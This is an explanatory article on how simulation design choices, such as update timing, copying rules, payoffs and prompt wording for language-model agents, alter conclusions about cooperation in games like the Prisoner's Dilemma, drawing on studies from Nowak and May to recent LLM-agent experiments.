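# How simulation design choices change conclusions about cooperation between AI agents

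## The parts of a cooperation simulation

A cooperation simulation is a computer experiment in which agents repeatedly play a game that sets each player's gain against the group's. Biologists and social scientists have used them since the 1980s to study how cooperation survives among self-interested players. AI researchers now use them to study what happens when many AI systems act for different people. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI assistants that share one rate-limited online service. Each assistant serves its user best by sending as many requests as it can, but if they all do that, the service slows down for everyone.

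To turn a question like this into a program, a researcher has to decide many details the question leaves open, such as who meets whom, when agents may change their behaviour, and how the program describes the game to them. The effect of these decisions on the result ranges from very small to decisive.

### Four games

The Prisoner's Dilemma dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, got a couple of colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. (The story about prison sentences came from Albert Tucker, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* explains.) Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. The usual payoffs are the ones that Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, picked for his computer tournaments. *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) gives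 them along with the common payoffs for a close relative, the snowdrift game:

| Own move | Other's move | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 0 |

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting scores 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

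Repetition can change this, because a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability $\delta$, and the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. A player who always cooperates expects a total of $3/(1-\delta)$. A player who always defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of $5+\delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation earns more whenever $\delta$ is above one half. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments in which each round had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of being the last. With the payoffs in the table and this partner, steady cooperation would earn an expected 30 points against 14 for defection at the 10% setting, and 12 against 8 at 25%. At 75% it would earn 4 against about 5.3, so changing only the chance of ending can make defection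 the better policy.

Repetition does not guarantee cooperation. Against a partner who always defects, defection is the best reply however long the game lasts. If both players know which round is the last, they should defect in it, because no later round can reward cooperation. They should then defect in the round before for the same reason, and so on back to the first round. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review by Szabó and Fáth, notes that people in experiments often cooperate anyway.

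The snowdrift game is named after two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift, who can both drive on if at least one of them digs. Its payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the 0 and the 1 swapped, which makes cooperating the best reply to a defector. As *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) sets out, a well-mixed population, where any agent is equally likely to meet any other, reaches a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. With the numbers above, the two types do equally well when a third of the population cooperates.

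The public goods game extends the dilemma to groups. Each of $n$ players either keeps one unit or puts it into a common pot, which the game multiplies by $k$ and shares equally among all players. If $n_c$ players contribute, each player receives $kn_c/n$, plus 1 if it kept its unit. Willis and colleagues set $k=2$. In a group of four, a player therefore gets back only half of the unit it contributes, but each player earns 2 if all contribute and 1 if none do.

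In price competition, two firms sell the same product at the same cost and post their prices. If both charge the price that maximises their joint profit, either can take the other's customers by charging slightly less, so in the simplest version the only one-round equilibrium is a price equal to cost. Cooperation here is collusion at the customers' expense. Economists call a price above the one-round competitive level supracompetitive.

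### One pass through the loop

*An Introduction to ABED* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2018), which presents a free simulation program, lists four things a modeller has to specify: the number of agents, the game, the rule for who gets to revise their behaviour and when, and the rule by which they revise it. The program only matches agents at random, so a general list must add who meets whom. Simulations that use language models also require a choice of how to word the game. The 2026 simulation by Willis and colleagues illustrates these choices, with 512 users who each have an AI assistant whose strategy comes from one of three language models and has either a "Collective" or a "Selfish" disposition.

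The program first matches the agents by drawing them at random into groups of 4 (or, in a separate experiment, 64) until each has played in four games. A designer could choose a different population structure, such as a lattice on which each agent meets only its neighbours, or a network with a few hubs that meet almost everybody. Matching also involves smaller choices. For example, *Agent-Based Evolutionary Dynamics in 1 population*, the documentation of the ABED program, lists a setting for whether agents may play against themselves.

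Then the agents choose their actions. Each game lasts 20 rounds, and an assistant sees only how many players cooperated in the previous round. The designer decides whether players move simultaneously or in turn, and whether to add action noise, a chance that an agent's move differs from the one it intended. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) gave each move a 10% chance of flipping in some of their two-player matches, so both moves came out as intended in 81% of rounds. If the agent is a language model, the wording of the game also matters, as does the way the program handles unreadable answers. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) give a model one more try after an unreadable answer, and if that fails too, the program records a defection.

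The program then calculates payoffs by adding up each assistant's rewards and rescaling the totals to lie between 0 and 1. A designer can add payoff noise, meaning random variation in the rewards. Even without it, scores depend partly on luck, because an assistant that has played only a few games may score well just from being placed in a generous group.

After that the agents revise. Each assistant $i$ looks at one other assistant $j$, chosen at random, and copies its language model and disposition with probability

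$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi_j-\pi_i)}}$$

where $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are the two rescaled payoffs and $\beta$ is the selection strength, which sets how much a difference in payoff matters. Willis and colleagues use $\beta=1$. Two payoffs can differ by at most 1, so the probability always stays between about 27% and 73%. Assistants therefore quite often copy someone who did worse than they did, which is imitation noise. Finally each assistant's model and disposition both have a 0.25% chance of random replacement.

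The 2025 study instead handled revision with a Moran process, a replacement rule from population biology. The program picks one player to clone, with a probability proportional to its payoff, and the clone replaces a player drawn at random. This repeats until everyone has the same disposition. A disposition that dies out can never return, whereas the random replacements in the 2026 study keep bringing lost types back. The Moran process also changes only one player per step, while the 2026 simulation gives all 512 assistants a chance to revise in every generation. Under synchronous updating, all agents revise at the same moment, from the same past state. Under asynchronous updating, they revise at different moments, and each sees the changes made before. In 1993, switching from synchronous to asynchronous updating was enough to remove cooperation from a well-known grid model.

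The last part of a simulation is the outcome measure, usually the cooperation rate, which is the share of all choices that are cooperative. Willis and colleagues instead report how many assistants end up with the Collective disposition and how close the group's total reward comes to the best possible. A population could consist entirely of Collective assistants and still defect more often than it cooperates. When the researchers tested the Collective strategies for the public goods game on every possible history of a short four-player game, those from Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 68% of the time and those from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite only 39%.

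### Three kinds of agent

The oldest simulations use fixed strategies under selection. Each agent follows one strategy, such as tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move), and only the number of agents using each strategy changes. Biologists usually treat the replacement of one strategy by another as a death and a birth, while economists tend to treat it as an agent's decision to switch. The designer mainly chooses how strategies are replaced (the replacement rule) and how strongly payoffs affect which ones spread (the selection strength).

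Trial-and-error learners change their own behaviour as they go. A typical learner keeps a running estimate of what each action has earned, mostly picks the action that looks best, and occasionally tries another. Many of the pricing algorithms that economists study work this way. The designer must set how quickly new results override old ones and how often the agent experiments. The designer also chooses whether the agent revises only the value of the action it took (chosen-action learning) or also the values of actions it did not take.

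LLM agents are large language models that play the game or write a strategy for it. Their output reflects habits from training, and they receive the game only as text. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, two models play ten rounds, and the program prompts each for a move in every round. The tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* also worked move by move and produced almost 32,000 decisions, each with the model's stated reasons. In this set-up, the model repeatedly receives the game's description and a growing history, so a quirk in how it reads the text can affect its move in every round and how the other player responds.

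In both of their studies, Willis and colleagues have the language model write a strategy once. The model describes its strategy in plain language, a second query turns the description into Python code, and the code then plays without further queries to the model. They generated 9,216 strategies this way for the 2026 study. People can read and test the code before it plays, and querying the model only once per strategy, rather than at every move, makes populations of hundreds practical. Willis and colleagues also cited evidence from 2024 that models prompted for single moves failed to detect even an opponent that mirrored them, though this evidence concerns older models and may no longer hold.

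When a model writes code to play the game, the wording of the game affects the model's choices only once, as it writes the code. After that, the code is a fixed strategy like tit-for-tat, though usually more complicated, and researchers can put it under selection like any other strategy. A model that writes a forgiving strategy may not be forgiving when it picks each move itself, so "a language model cooperates" can mean either that its code cooperates or that it cooperates when choosing move by move. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses an intermediate design, in which each model writes a new program for every block of ten rounds and can read its opponent's previous program first.

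### Changes of level and reversals

Almost any change to a simulation alters its numerical results a little. A change is a reversal if it flips the qualitative conclusion, such as which behaviour wins or whether some factor helps or hurts cooperation, and a change of level otherwise.

The 2026 results of Willis and colleagues include an example of each. When the groups grew from 4 to 64 players, the share of Collective assistants in the public goods game fell from 40% to 11%. Selfish assistants had the majority both times, so the level changed but the winner did not. In a common-pool game, where players harvest a shared stock that regrows if they hold back, the Collective share fell by a similar amount, from 56% to 19%, but this time the majority shifted from Collective to Selfish assistants.

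Whether a result counts as a reversal therefore depends on the question. The answer to whether larger groups are bad for Collective assistants is the same in both games. A change of level can still be large even when no majority flips. In the public goods game, the total reward fell from 65% to 4% of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best. Varying selection strength had a milder effect. It changed the numbers, but larger groups still carried the greater risk of a poor outcome.

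### When sensitivity is a defect

A simulation can be good even if its results change with its settings. Four assistants sharing an online service are in a different situation from sixty-four, and a simulation that gave the same result for both might well be missing something.

Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009), in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, distinguish core assumptions, which the modeller includes because they seem important, from accessory assumptions, which are included only because the program will not run without them. An artefact is a significant result caused by an accessory assumption that the modeller wrongly believes to be harmless. Their example is a model on a grid of square cells whose main result disappears when the cells are hexagonal, although the modeller never meant to make a claim about cell shape. An artefact differs from a programming error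 because the code does what the modeller intended.

Simulations that use language models have many more possible sources of artefacts. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each with the same instruction to be strategic and maximise its payoff. The cooperation rate was 98.2% when the instruction was a plain paragraph and 23.0% when it was a descriptive bullet list. Changing how the program displayed the history of play moved the rate by at most 6.2 percentage points. A researcher who had tried only one format for the instruction would have reported either near-perfect cooperation or mostly defection, depending on the format.

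Ye and colleagues call a choice context-relevant if it represents a real condition of the thing under study, and context-irrelevant if it belongs only to the implementation. They also separate design-level changes, which alter the simulated situation itself, from representation-level changes, which alter only its description to the model. A representation-level change can be context-relevant, and a design-level change can be context-irrelevant. For example, they classify describing the moves in moral terms ("cooperate fairly" or "exploit") as a representation-level change that is context-relevant. They classify how often agents become active in their social-media simulation as a design-level choice that is irrelevant to the claim they were testing.

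Whether a design choice is part of what a simulation studies or an artefact of how it was built can depend on the claim. Synchronous updating is realistic if every shop in a town reprices overnight, but it is an artefact if the programmer used it only because it was the easiest loop to write. Ye and colleagues want to simulate people, so it is irrelevant to their claim whether a prompt uses a bullet list or a paragraph, since neither format represents anything about a person. For someone who studies deployed AI agents, the prompt is part of the system, and one company may write its prompts as lists where another writes paragraphs. A 75-point gap between the formats would then be a real difference between two products. Researchers need to decide which claim they are making before they see the results, because afterwards it is too easy to dismiss an unwelcome number as an artefact.

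## The order in which agents update on a grid

The grid model that lost its cooperation in 1993 came from Martin Nowak and Robert May's 1992 paper, *Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos*. Its agents have no memory, and each one always cooperates or always defects until it copies another agent. Cooperation survives because agents interact only with their neighbours. In a well-mixed population playing the same game, the cooperators would disappear. The mathematician Karl Sigmund took the result as evidence that territory favours cooperation among living things.

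### Nowak and May's model

Each square of a grid holds one agent, and in each generation every agent plays one round with each of its eight neighbours and one with itself. When two cooperators meet, each gets 1. A defector gets $b$, a number between 1 and 2, from each cooperator it meets. All other payoffs are 0. An agent facing a defector therefore gets 0 whether it cooperates or defects, which puts the game on the border between the Prisoner's Dilemma and the snowdrift game. All agents then update at the same moment, each adopting the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its eight neighbours. No step involves chance.

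With $b=1.9$, a single defector on a grid of cooperators earns $8b=15.2$. A cooperator with no defector nearby earns 1 from each of its eight neighbours and 1 from itself, for a total of 9. All eight of the defector's neighbours therefore copy it, forming a 3×3 block of defectors.

The defectors in this block earn much less than the lone defector did. The one in the centre has only defectors for neighbours and scores 0. The middle defector on each side touches three cooperators and scores $3b=5.7$. Each corner defector touches five and scores $5b=9.5$, slightly more than the 9 scored by a cooperator with no defecting neighbours. All sixteen cooperators around the block have a corner defector among their neighbours, so they all switch to defecting, and the block grows to 5×5.

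The corners of the larger block also score 9.5 and go on converting the cooperators near them. But the sides are now so long that the middle defector of each has no corner among its neighbours. It scores 5.7, sees a cooperator just outside the block with 6, and turns back to cooperation. The cooperator facing it does not switch, because the best score it can see is the 9 of the cooperators behind it. This step leaves 41 defectors, in a square with a notch in each side:

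```
D D D C D D D
D D D C D D D
D D D D D D D
C C D D D C C
D D D D D D D
D D D C D D D
D D D C D D D
```

Defectors gain at corners if $5b>9$, and cooperators gain along straight edges if $3b<6$. Both conditions hold when $b$ is between 1.8 and 2. Nowak's textbook *Evolutionary Dynamics* (2006) describes what follows in a slightly different version of the model. The pattern grows into a fractal that looks like a Persian carpet. From a random start, clusters of cooperators grow, collide and break up indefinitely, but the share of cooperators stays close to 30%.

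Unlike agents in the 1992 model, those in the textbook version do not play against themselves. This seemingly minor change lowers every cooperator's score by 1 and leaves defectors' scores unchanged. The range of $b$ in which both sides can gain ground moves down to between 1.6 and about 1.67, a third of its former width. At $b=1.9$, a defector on a straight edge still scores 5.7, but the cooperator facing it now scores only 5, so the defectors' edge no longer retreats. Nowak finds that only clusters of defectors can keep growing at such values. A programmer who rebuilt the 1992 model at $b=1.9$ and forgot the self-play would see defectors take over even without changing the timing of updates.

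### Updating one agent at a time

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center objected to the model updating every agent at once. They pointed out that people and animals seldom have a signal that makes them all act together, and one pair may be starting a game while another is finishing theirs. They therefore divided each generation into steps so short that at most one agent updated in each. Agents still copied the best scorer nearby, and the average time between an agent's updates stayed the same.

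Huberman and Glance ran the synchronous and asynchronous versions on a 99×99 grid with one defector in the centre. Synchronous updating reproduced Nowak and May's symmetrical pattern, in which cooperators persist indefinitely, and the pattern was still going after 217 generations. With asynchronous updating, every agent was defecting within about a hundred generations. They found the same rapid collapse whenever the starting grid contained at least one defector.

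The scores from the worked example help to explain the collapse. On a long straight edge between cooperators and defectors at $b=1.9$, each defector scores 5.7 and each cooperator facing it scores 6, so under synchronous updating the whole row of defectors switches together and the cooperators gain a row. If only one of those defectors switches, the defectors on either side of it each gain a fourth cooperating neighbour, which raises their scores to $4b=7.6$. No cooperator next to them scores more than 7, so they keep defecting. When the agent that switched next updates, it has a neighbour scoring 7.6 and goes back to defecting, unless something else nearby has changed in the meantime.

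Defectors do not need their neighbours to update at the same time as them. Any defector with five cooperating neighbours scores 9.5, more than any cooperator can, so it converts them just as well whether they update one at a time or all together. Nowak's textbook has a more general explanation, which is that random timing breaks up straight boundaries, and irregular boundaries favour defectors.

Huberman and Glance also tried giving the agents old information. Agents still updated one at a time, but they compared scores from some time before. The longer the delay, the more cooperation there was in the long run, and delays of several generations also lengthened the unsettled period at the start. The paper gives no cooperation rates for these runs, so it is hard to judge the size of the effect. Still, it suggests that synchronous updating helps cooperators partly because nobody can react to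 what a neighbour has only just done. Huberman and Glance themselves warned against treating delayed updating as equivalent to synchronous updating. (Delay between two players who meet repeatedly is a different matter, because each of them can reward or punish the other's earlier moves.)

### How far the collapse extends

Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer replied in 1994 with *More Spatial Games*, which compares deterministic with random rules, discrete with continuous time, and regular grids with random arrangements of agents. They found that cooperators can survive under many of these conditions, including asynchronous updating. Carlos Grilo and Luís Correia later accepted this but objected that the evidence was presented as snapshots of the grid, which make it hard to tell how much the change in timing had reduced cooperation.

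In one example in Nowak's textbook, a 3×3 cluster of cooperators not only survives but spreads through a world of defectors. The example uses asynchronous updating, no self-play and $b=1.59$. A defector with five cooperating neighbours then scores 7.95, just below the 8 that a cooperator with no defecting neighbours gets, so the corners that drove the collapse in Huberman and Glance's run no longer have an advantage.

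Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, simulated 1,681 games. They fixed the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1 and for mutual defection at 0, then varied the payoff $T$ for exploiting a cooperator from 0 to 2 and the payoff $S$ for being exploited from −1 to 1. Nowak and May's game is the case $S=0$, $T=b$. Roca and colleagues ran each game 100 times with 10,000 agents, and repeated the simulations with four copying rules and both synchronous and asynchronous updates. They gave the asynchronous runs the same total number of updates as the synchronous ones.

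Roca and colleagues concluded that an effect of timing is "the exception rather than the rule", and repeated this in a 2009 review, *Evolutionary game theory*. Two of the copying rules gave nearly the same results whether agents updated simultaneously or one at a time. When agents always copied the best scorer, the results differed mainly in snowdrift games with $T$ above about 1.67 and $S$ below about 0.3. Roca and colleagues place Huberman and Glance's game in this region.

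This gives an approximate range of $b$ for Nowak and May's type of game: timing matters little up to about 1.67 and can matter a great deal above it. The figure does not carry over exactly to the 1992 model, because the agents of Roca and colleagues do not play against themselves. The same number came up earlier because, without self-play, 5/3 is the value of $b$ at which cooperators stop replacing defectors on a straight edge.

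The timing of updates may make little difference even when agents always copy the best scorer. *Evolution of Cooperation in Spatial Traveler's Dilemma Game* uses that rule on grids with four and eight neighbours. In its game, two players each name a sum of money, and the lower claim earns a bonus. Synchronous and asynchronous updating produced very similar results.

### Where asynchronous updating helps

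Up to this point, asynchronous updating has either hurt cooperation or made little difference. Grilo and Correia, two Portuguese computer scientists, found that it more often helps. They suspected that earlier studies had found harm because their agents always copied the best scorer, so they varied the copying rule along with everything else. In Grilo and Correia, in *The Influence of Asynchronous Dynamics in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, an agent cooperates next with probability

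$$p_C=\frac{\sum_{\text{cooperators}}G^{\,d}}{\sum_{\text{all}}G^{\,d}}$$

where $G$ is an agent's average payoff and both sums run over the agent itself and its neighbours. If $d$ is very large, the best scorer's strategy always wins. If $d=1$, each strategy wins in proportion to what its users earned, so agents fairly often take up the less successful one. Lower values of $d$ therefore mean more imitation noise.

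They also varied the degree of synchrony by giving every agent the same probability $\alpha$ of updating in each time step, from 1 (fully synchronous) down to 0.1. They considered one-at-a-time updating as artificial as fully synchronous updating, since it assumes that no two decisions ever overlap and that other agents learn of each one instantly. They simulated 2,500 agents on grids, grids with some links rewired at random, and networks with hubs.

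In the large majority of these settings, cooperation rose as updating became less synchronous. The exceptions had very large values of $d$, which means almost no imitation noise. Cooperation usually changed gradually with $\alpha$, but in some settings there was none under full synchrony ($\alpha = 1$) and it appeared once $\alpha$ fell below a critical value. That value was often very close to 1, so a finding that "cooperation dies out" in such a model would hold only when updating is fully or almost fully synchronous.

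Asynchronous updating changes the cooperation rate because agents act at different times, whether or not their order is random. Asynchronous updating is usually also random, so Grilo and Correia tested whether the randomness was responsible by giving each agent a fixed place in a repeating schedule. In the cases where timing made any difference on the rewired grids, random updating moved the cooperation rate by about 15 percentage points on average from its synchronous value, and the fixed schedule moved it by about 14.

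Grilo and Correia (2009), in *The Influence of the Update Dynamics on the Evolution of the Cooperation*, extended the comparison to the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator and defecting is the best reply to a defector. Their conclusion was again that asynchronous updating generally favours cooperation. In Grilo and Correia, in *Network Regularity and the Influence of Asynchronism on the Evolution of Cooperation*, they used the same space of payoffs as Roca and colleagues and averaged the share of cooperators over all games of each type. On an eight-neighbour grid of 10,000 agents, they got these averages:

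| Game | Copy the best, synchronous | Copy the best, one at a time | Copy in proportion to payoff, synchronous | Copy in proportion to payoff, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 17.9% | 16.4% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Snowdrift | 59.6% | 49.1% | 50.4% | 64.9% |
| Stag hunt | 95.2% | 96.4% | 60.1% | 74.6% |

In the snowdrift game, the same change of timing lowers cooperation by about 10 points under one copying rule and raises it by about 14 under the other. Average cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma barely changes, which shows how unrepresentative Huberman and Glance's example was. But in a small region of Prisoner's Dilemma games with proportional copying, synchronous updating leaves only defectors while one-at-a-time updating leaves mostly or only cooperators, the opposite of Huberman and Glance's 1993 result.

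The table also suggests that the affected region is wider than Roca and colleagues described. Snowdrift games with $T$ above 1.67 and $S$ below 0.3 make up only a tenth of all snowdrift games. Even if cooperation in that tenth fell from 100% to zero, the average across snowdrift games would drop by 10 percentage points, but it dropped by 10.5. Some of the loss must therefore come from other snowdrift games, and Grilo and Correia illustrate one, at $S=0.6$ and $T=1.6$.

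### What decides the direction

The claims "usually helps" and "the exception rather than the rule" can be reconciled, because the answer depends on which copying rules a study includes. In *What Makes the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game Sensitive to Asynchronism?*, Grilo and Correia tested a rule under which an agent looks at one random neighbour and copies it only if the neighbour scored higher, with a probability that grows with the difference in scores. The cooperation rate stayed about the same at every level of synchrony. Roca and colleagues had found the same for this rule and a close variant.

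Grilo and Correia then altered the rules to find out which feature was responsible. When they let agents sometimes copy a neighbour who had scored less, timing started to matter. When they barred agents from switching to the less successful strategy under the proportional rule, which is sensitive to timing, most of that sensitivity disappeared. Because each test changed only one feature, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of two unrelated rules. A strong tendency to imitate the best neighbour also made the outcome more sensitive to timing, but this effect was weaker.

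Imitation noise makes asynchronous updating helpful in most of these simulations. If agents copy only those who did better, and do so gradually, timing hardly matters. Asynchronous updating harms cooperation only when agents always copy the best scorer on a very regular network. Rewiring 5% of the grid's links turned the average loss in the snowdrift game into a gain, with 59.0% cooperation under synchronous updating and 62.6% under one-at-a-time updating. The gain can be much larger on networks with hubs. On one such network, asynchronous updating raised average cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 8% to 64% when agents added up their payoffs from all partners, but only from 7% to 9% when they averaged them.

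Regularity matters because clusters of cooperators on an eight-neighbour grid with noiseless copying often grow by advancing along a straight front. Asynchronous updating roughens and slows the front, and the grid can end up with many small clusters that never join because defectors separate them. An irregular network has no straight fronts, so asynchronous updating can't disrupt growth in this way.

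Even on a perfectly regular grid, however, either update order can favour cooperation. If each agent has only four neighbours, the straight edges of clusters often freeze once they form, and clusters grow mainly through their irregular parts. The result then depends on how early the straight edges appear. At $S=-0.05$ and $T=1.4$, synchronous updating keeps the grid changing too much for cooperators to form compact clusters, while one-at-a-time updating lets their clusters grow to a fair size before the edges freeze. At $S=-0.4$ and $T=1.15$, one-at-a-time updating freezes the clusters while they are still small, but synchronous updating lets one cluster take over most of the grid. Both games are Prisoner's Dilemmas with the same copying rule. A regular network and noiseless copying make it possible for the update order to harm cooperation, but whether it does depends on the payoffs.

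Whether update order changes the conclusion can also depend on the strategies available to the agents. EvoLudo's *Cooperation in structured populations*, an online tutorial with simulations, covers snowdrift games in which each agent cooperates with some probability instead of always or never. In these games, placing agents on a grid promotes cooperation if they update asynchronously and inhibits it if they update synchronously. In one synchronous example, EvoLudo reports about 10% cooperation on the grid, compared with 30% in a well-mixed population at the same settings. When each agent must either always cooperate or always defect, EvoLudo finds that the grid does not promote cooperation in this game under either kind of timing.

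### When payoffs change along with timing

One model seems to contradict the finding that asynchronous updating usually helps cooperation on irregular networks. Righi and Takács (2013), in *Parallel versus Sequential Update and the Evolution of Cooperation*, put 200 agents on a random network whose links are either friendly or hostile. A third of the agents always cooperate, a third always defect, and the rest cooperate with friends and defect against enemies. Links can switch between friendly and hostile, and agents can drop a strained link and find a new partner. With parallel updating, unconditional cooperators came to dominate in a substantial number of runs. With sequential updating at the same settings, defection took over. Cooperators survived sequential updating only if agents changed partners much more readily than strategies. Righi and Takács concluded that models which assume parallel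 updating may not generalise.

Their two versions differ in how agents play and compare payoffs, as well as in timing. In the parallel version, agents play all their neighbours and compare average payoffs. In the sequential version, the program picks one linked pair, the two play a single game, and the one with the lower payoff may copy the other. Two players who make the same choice tie, and a defector earns more than a cooperator, so the only agent that ever copies is a cooperator that has just played a defector.

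Under that rule, imitation can reduce the number of unconditional cooperators but never increase it, whatever the order of play. This is consistent with Righi and Takács's observation that, with sequential updating, the share of unconditional cooperators never rose above its initial one third. Averaging gives cooperators a chance because a cooperator with mostly cooperative neighbors can earn more than a defector surrounded by defectors. Righi and Takács name averaging as the main reason for the difference.

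Their result is better evidence about how agents measure success than about when they update. Separating the two would require running the sequential version with averaged payoffs. Roca and colleagues took a similar precaution in their own asynchronous runs by having the chosen agent and all its neighbours play their full set of games before the agent updates. Every score compared is therefore the same as synchronous play would have produced on the same grid.

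## Turn-taking and delay between two players

On a grid, the timing of updates matters because agents copy their neighbours. When the same two players meet repeatedly, timing determines what each knows about the other's latest move and how soon it can respond.

### What each player knows

In a simultaneous game, neither player knows the other's current choice when making its own. The game is still simultaneous if one player decides in the morning and the other decides in the afternoon without learning the first player's choice. Both players have the same information, which is the history of all completed rounds.

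In an alternating game, the players take turns, and each sees the other's last move before responding. Park, Nowak and Hilbe give the example of ibises that take turns leading their flock (*Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, 2022). The two players react to different pairs of recent moves, because one more move has happened by the time the second player decides.

In continuous time, either player can switch actions at any moment and can see what the other is currently doing. The only delay before a response is the time a player takes to notice and react.

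Alternation also affects the payoffs. In the simultaneous game a payoff belongs to a pair of moves, but when players move one at a time it is unclear which two moves make a pair. Park and colleagues therefore give each move its own payoff. Cooperating costs the player $c$ and gives the other player a larger benefit $b$, so defecting always saves $c$. The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 cannot be split up this way, because defecting gains a player 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Someone who switches a program from simultaneous to alternating play has to either change the payoffs or decide arbitrarily which moves form a round.

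### One mistake in two formats

Win-stay, lose-shift is a strategy that repeats its last move if that move turned out well and changes it otherwise. In practice it cooperates if both players' latest moves were the same, and defects if they differed. Suppose two players with this strategy are cooperating (C) until player A defects (D) by mistake in round 2:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
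| Simultaneous: A | C | D (error) | D | C | C | C | C |
| Simultaneous: B | C | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| Alternating: A, moving first | C | D (error) | C | D | D | C | D |
| Alternating: B | C | D | D | C | D | D | C |

In the simultaneous match, A defects again in round 3 because it scored well by exploiting B, and B defects because it scored badly when exploited. Both score badly when they defect together, so both return to cooperation.

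In the alternating match, B retaliates at once. A sees two defections in a row and goes back to cooperating. But B's defection has now been followed by A's cooperation, which B counts as a success, so B defects again. From then on, only every third move is cooperative, until another mistake happens to restore cooperation.

Tit-for-tat does badly whether two players move simultaneously or alternately. After one mistake, simultaneous players take turns exploiting each other, so half their moves are cooperative, while alternating players only defect. Over a long match, both versions still average half cooperation, because a later mistake can end a run of defections just as easily as it can start one. Sigmund and Nowak (1994), in *The alternating prisoner's dilemma*, report more generally that if strategies react only to the other player's last move, the overall payoff is the same in both formats,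 even though the sequence of moves can differ.

### Which strategies succeed in alternating play

Sigmund and Nowak found that win-stay, lose-shift often wins when evolving populations play simultaneously. In alternating play, populations tended towards generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection, and win-stay, lose-shift could succeed only with a longer memory. Marcus Frean also studied the alternating game in 1994, in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Without Synchrony*. According to Park and colleagues, the simulations of that year often led to strategies now called firm-but-fair, which always return cooperation and punish exploitation but randomise after mutual defection.

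Newth and Cornforth reached a similar conclusion in *The emergence of cooperation in the random asynchronous prisoner's dilemma* (2008). They varied the relative timing of moves in a Markov model, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Reciprocity seemed to be the key to cooperation when players moved at the same time. When players moved at different times, what the paper calls "guarded generosity" looked like a possible route to cooperation. The strategy that eventually dominated also depended on the reward for mutual cooperation.

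*Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) simulated competition among 26 simple strategies, with mistakes in 5% of moves and a benefit from cooperation of three times its cost. From random starting mixtures, 77% of populations ended up dominated by a strategy that punishes a defection once and then cooperates again whatever the other player does. Win-stay, lose-shift made up 0.4% of these populations. The other 23% of populations became entirely uncooperative. When the benefit was only twice the cost, the share of populations dominated by the forgiving strategy dropped to 33%.

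Park and colleagues worked out mathematically which strategies can sustain full cooperation in the alternating game, if a strategy remembers only each player's last move. Without errors, they are exactly the strategies that do so in the simultaneous game, and evolutionary simulations of the two formats produced almost identical cooperation rates. With errors, the formats differ. In the simultaneous game, win-stay, lose-shift can keep out every rival if $b>2c$ and errors are rare enough. In the alternating game, every strategy that sustains cooperation has to randomise. Firm-but-fair, for instance, has to cooperate after mutual defection with probability

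$$q=\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,b-c}{(1-2\varepsilon)(b+\varepsilon c)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the chance of an error. With $b=3$, $c=1$ and 2% errors, $q$ is about 65%. At this value, neither unconditional cooperators nor tit-for-tat players can do better against firm-but-fair than it does against itself. They can do equally well, though, so they may spread by chance, and cooperation tends not to last as long as in the simultaneous game.

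In the simulations with errors, alternating populations cooperated consistently less than simultaneous ones, most visibly when benefits and error rates were both intermediate. Cooperation was even less likely when chance decided who moved next. But when Park and colleagues gave players a memory of two rounds, the two formats had nearly the same cooperation rates. In this model, switching to alternating play at most changes how much the players cooperate, but it reverses which strategy wins.

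### Continuous time

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested continuous play on students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Pairs of students played for 60 seconds, switching between cooperation and defection as they liked while points accumulated, and then got new partners. In one comparison group, the minute consisted of eight subperiods, and players saw each other's choice only at the end of each. In another, they learned it only when the minute was over. Mutual cooperation paid 10 points and being exploited paid 0, while the other two payoffs varied. The median rates of mutual cooperation, once the students had some practice, were:

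| Payoff for exploiting | Payoff for mutual defection | Continuous | Eight subperiods | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |

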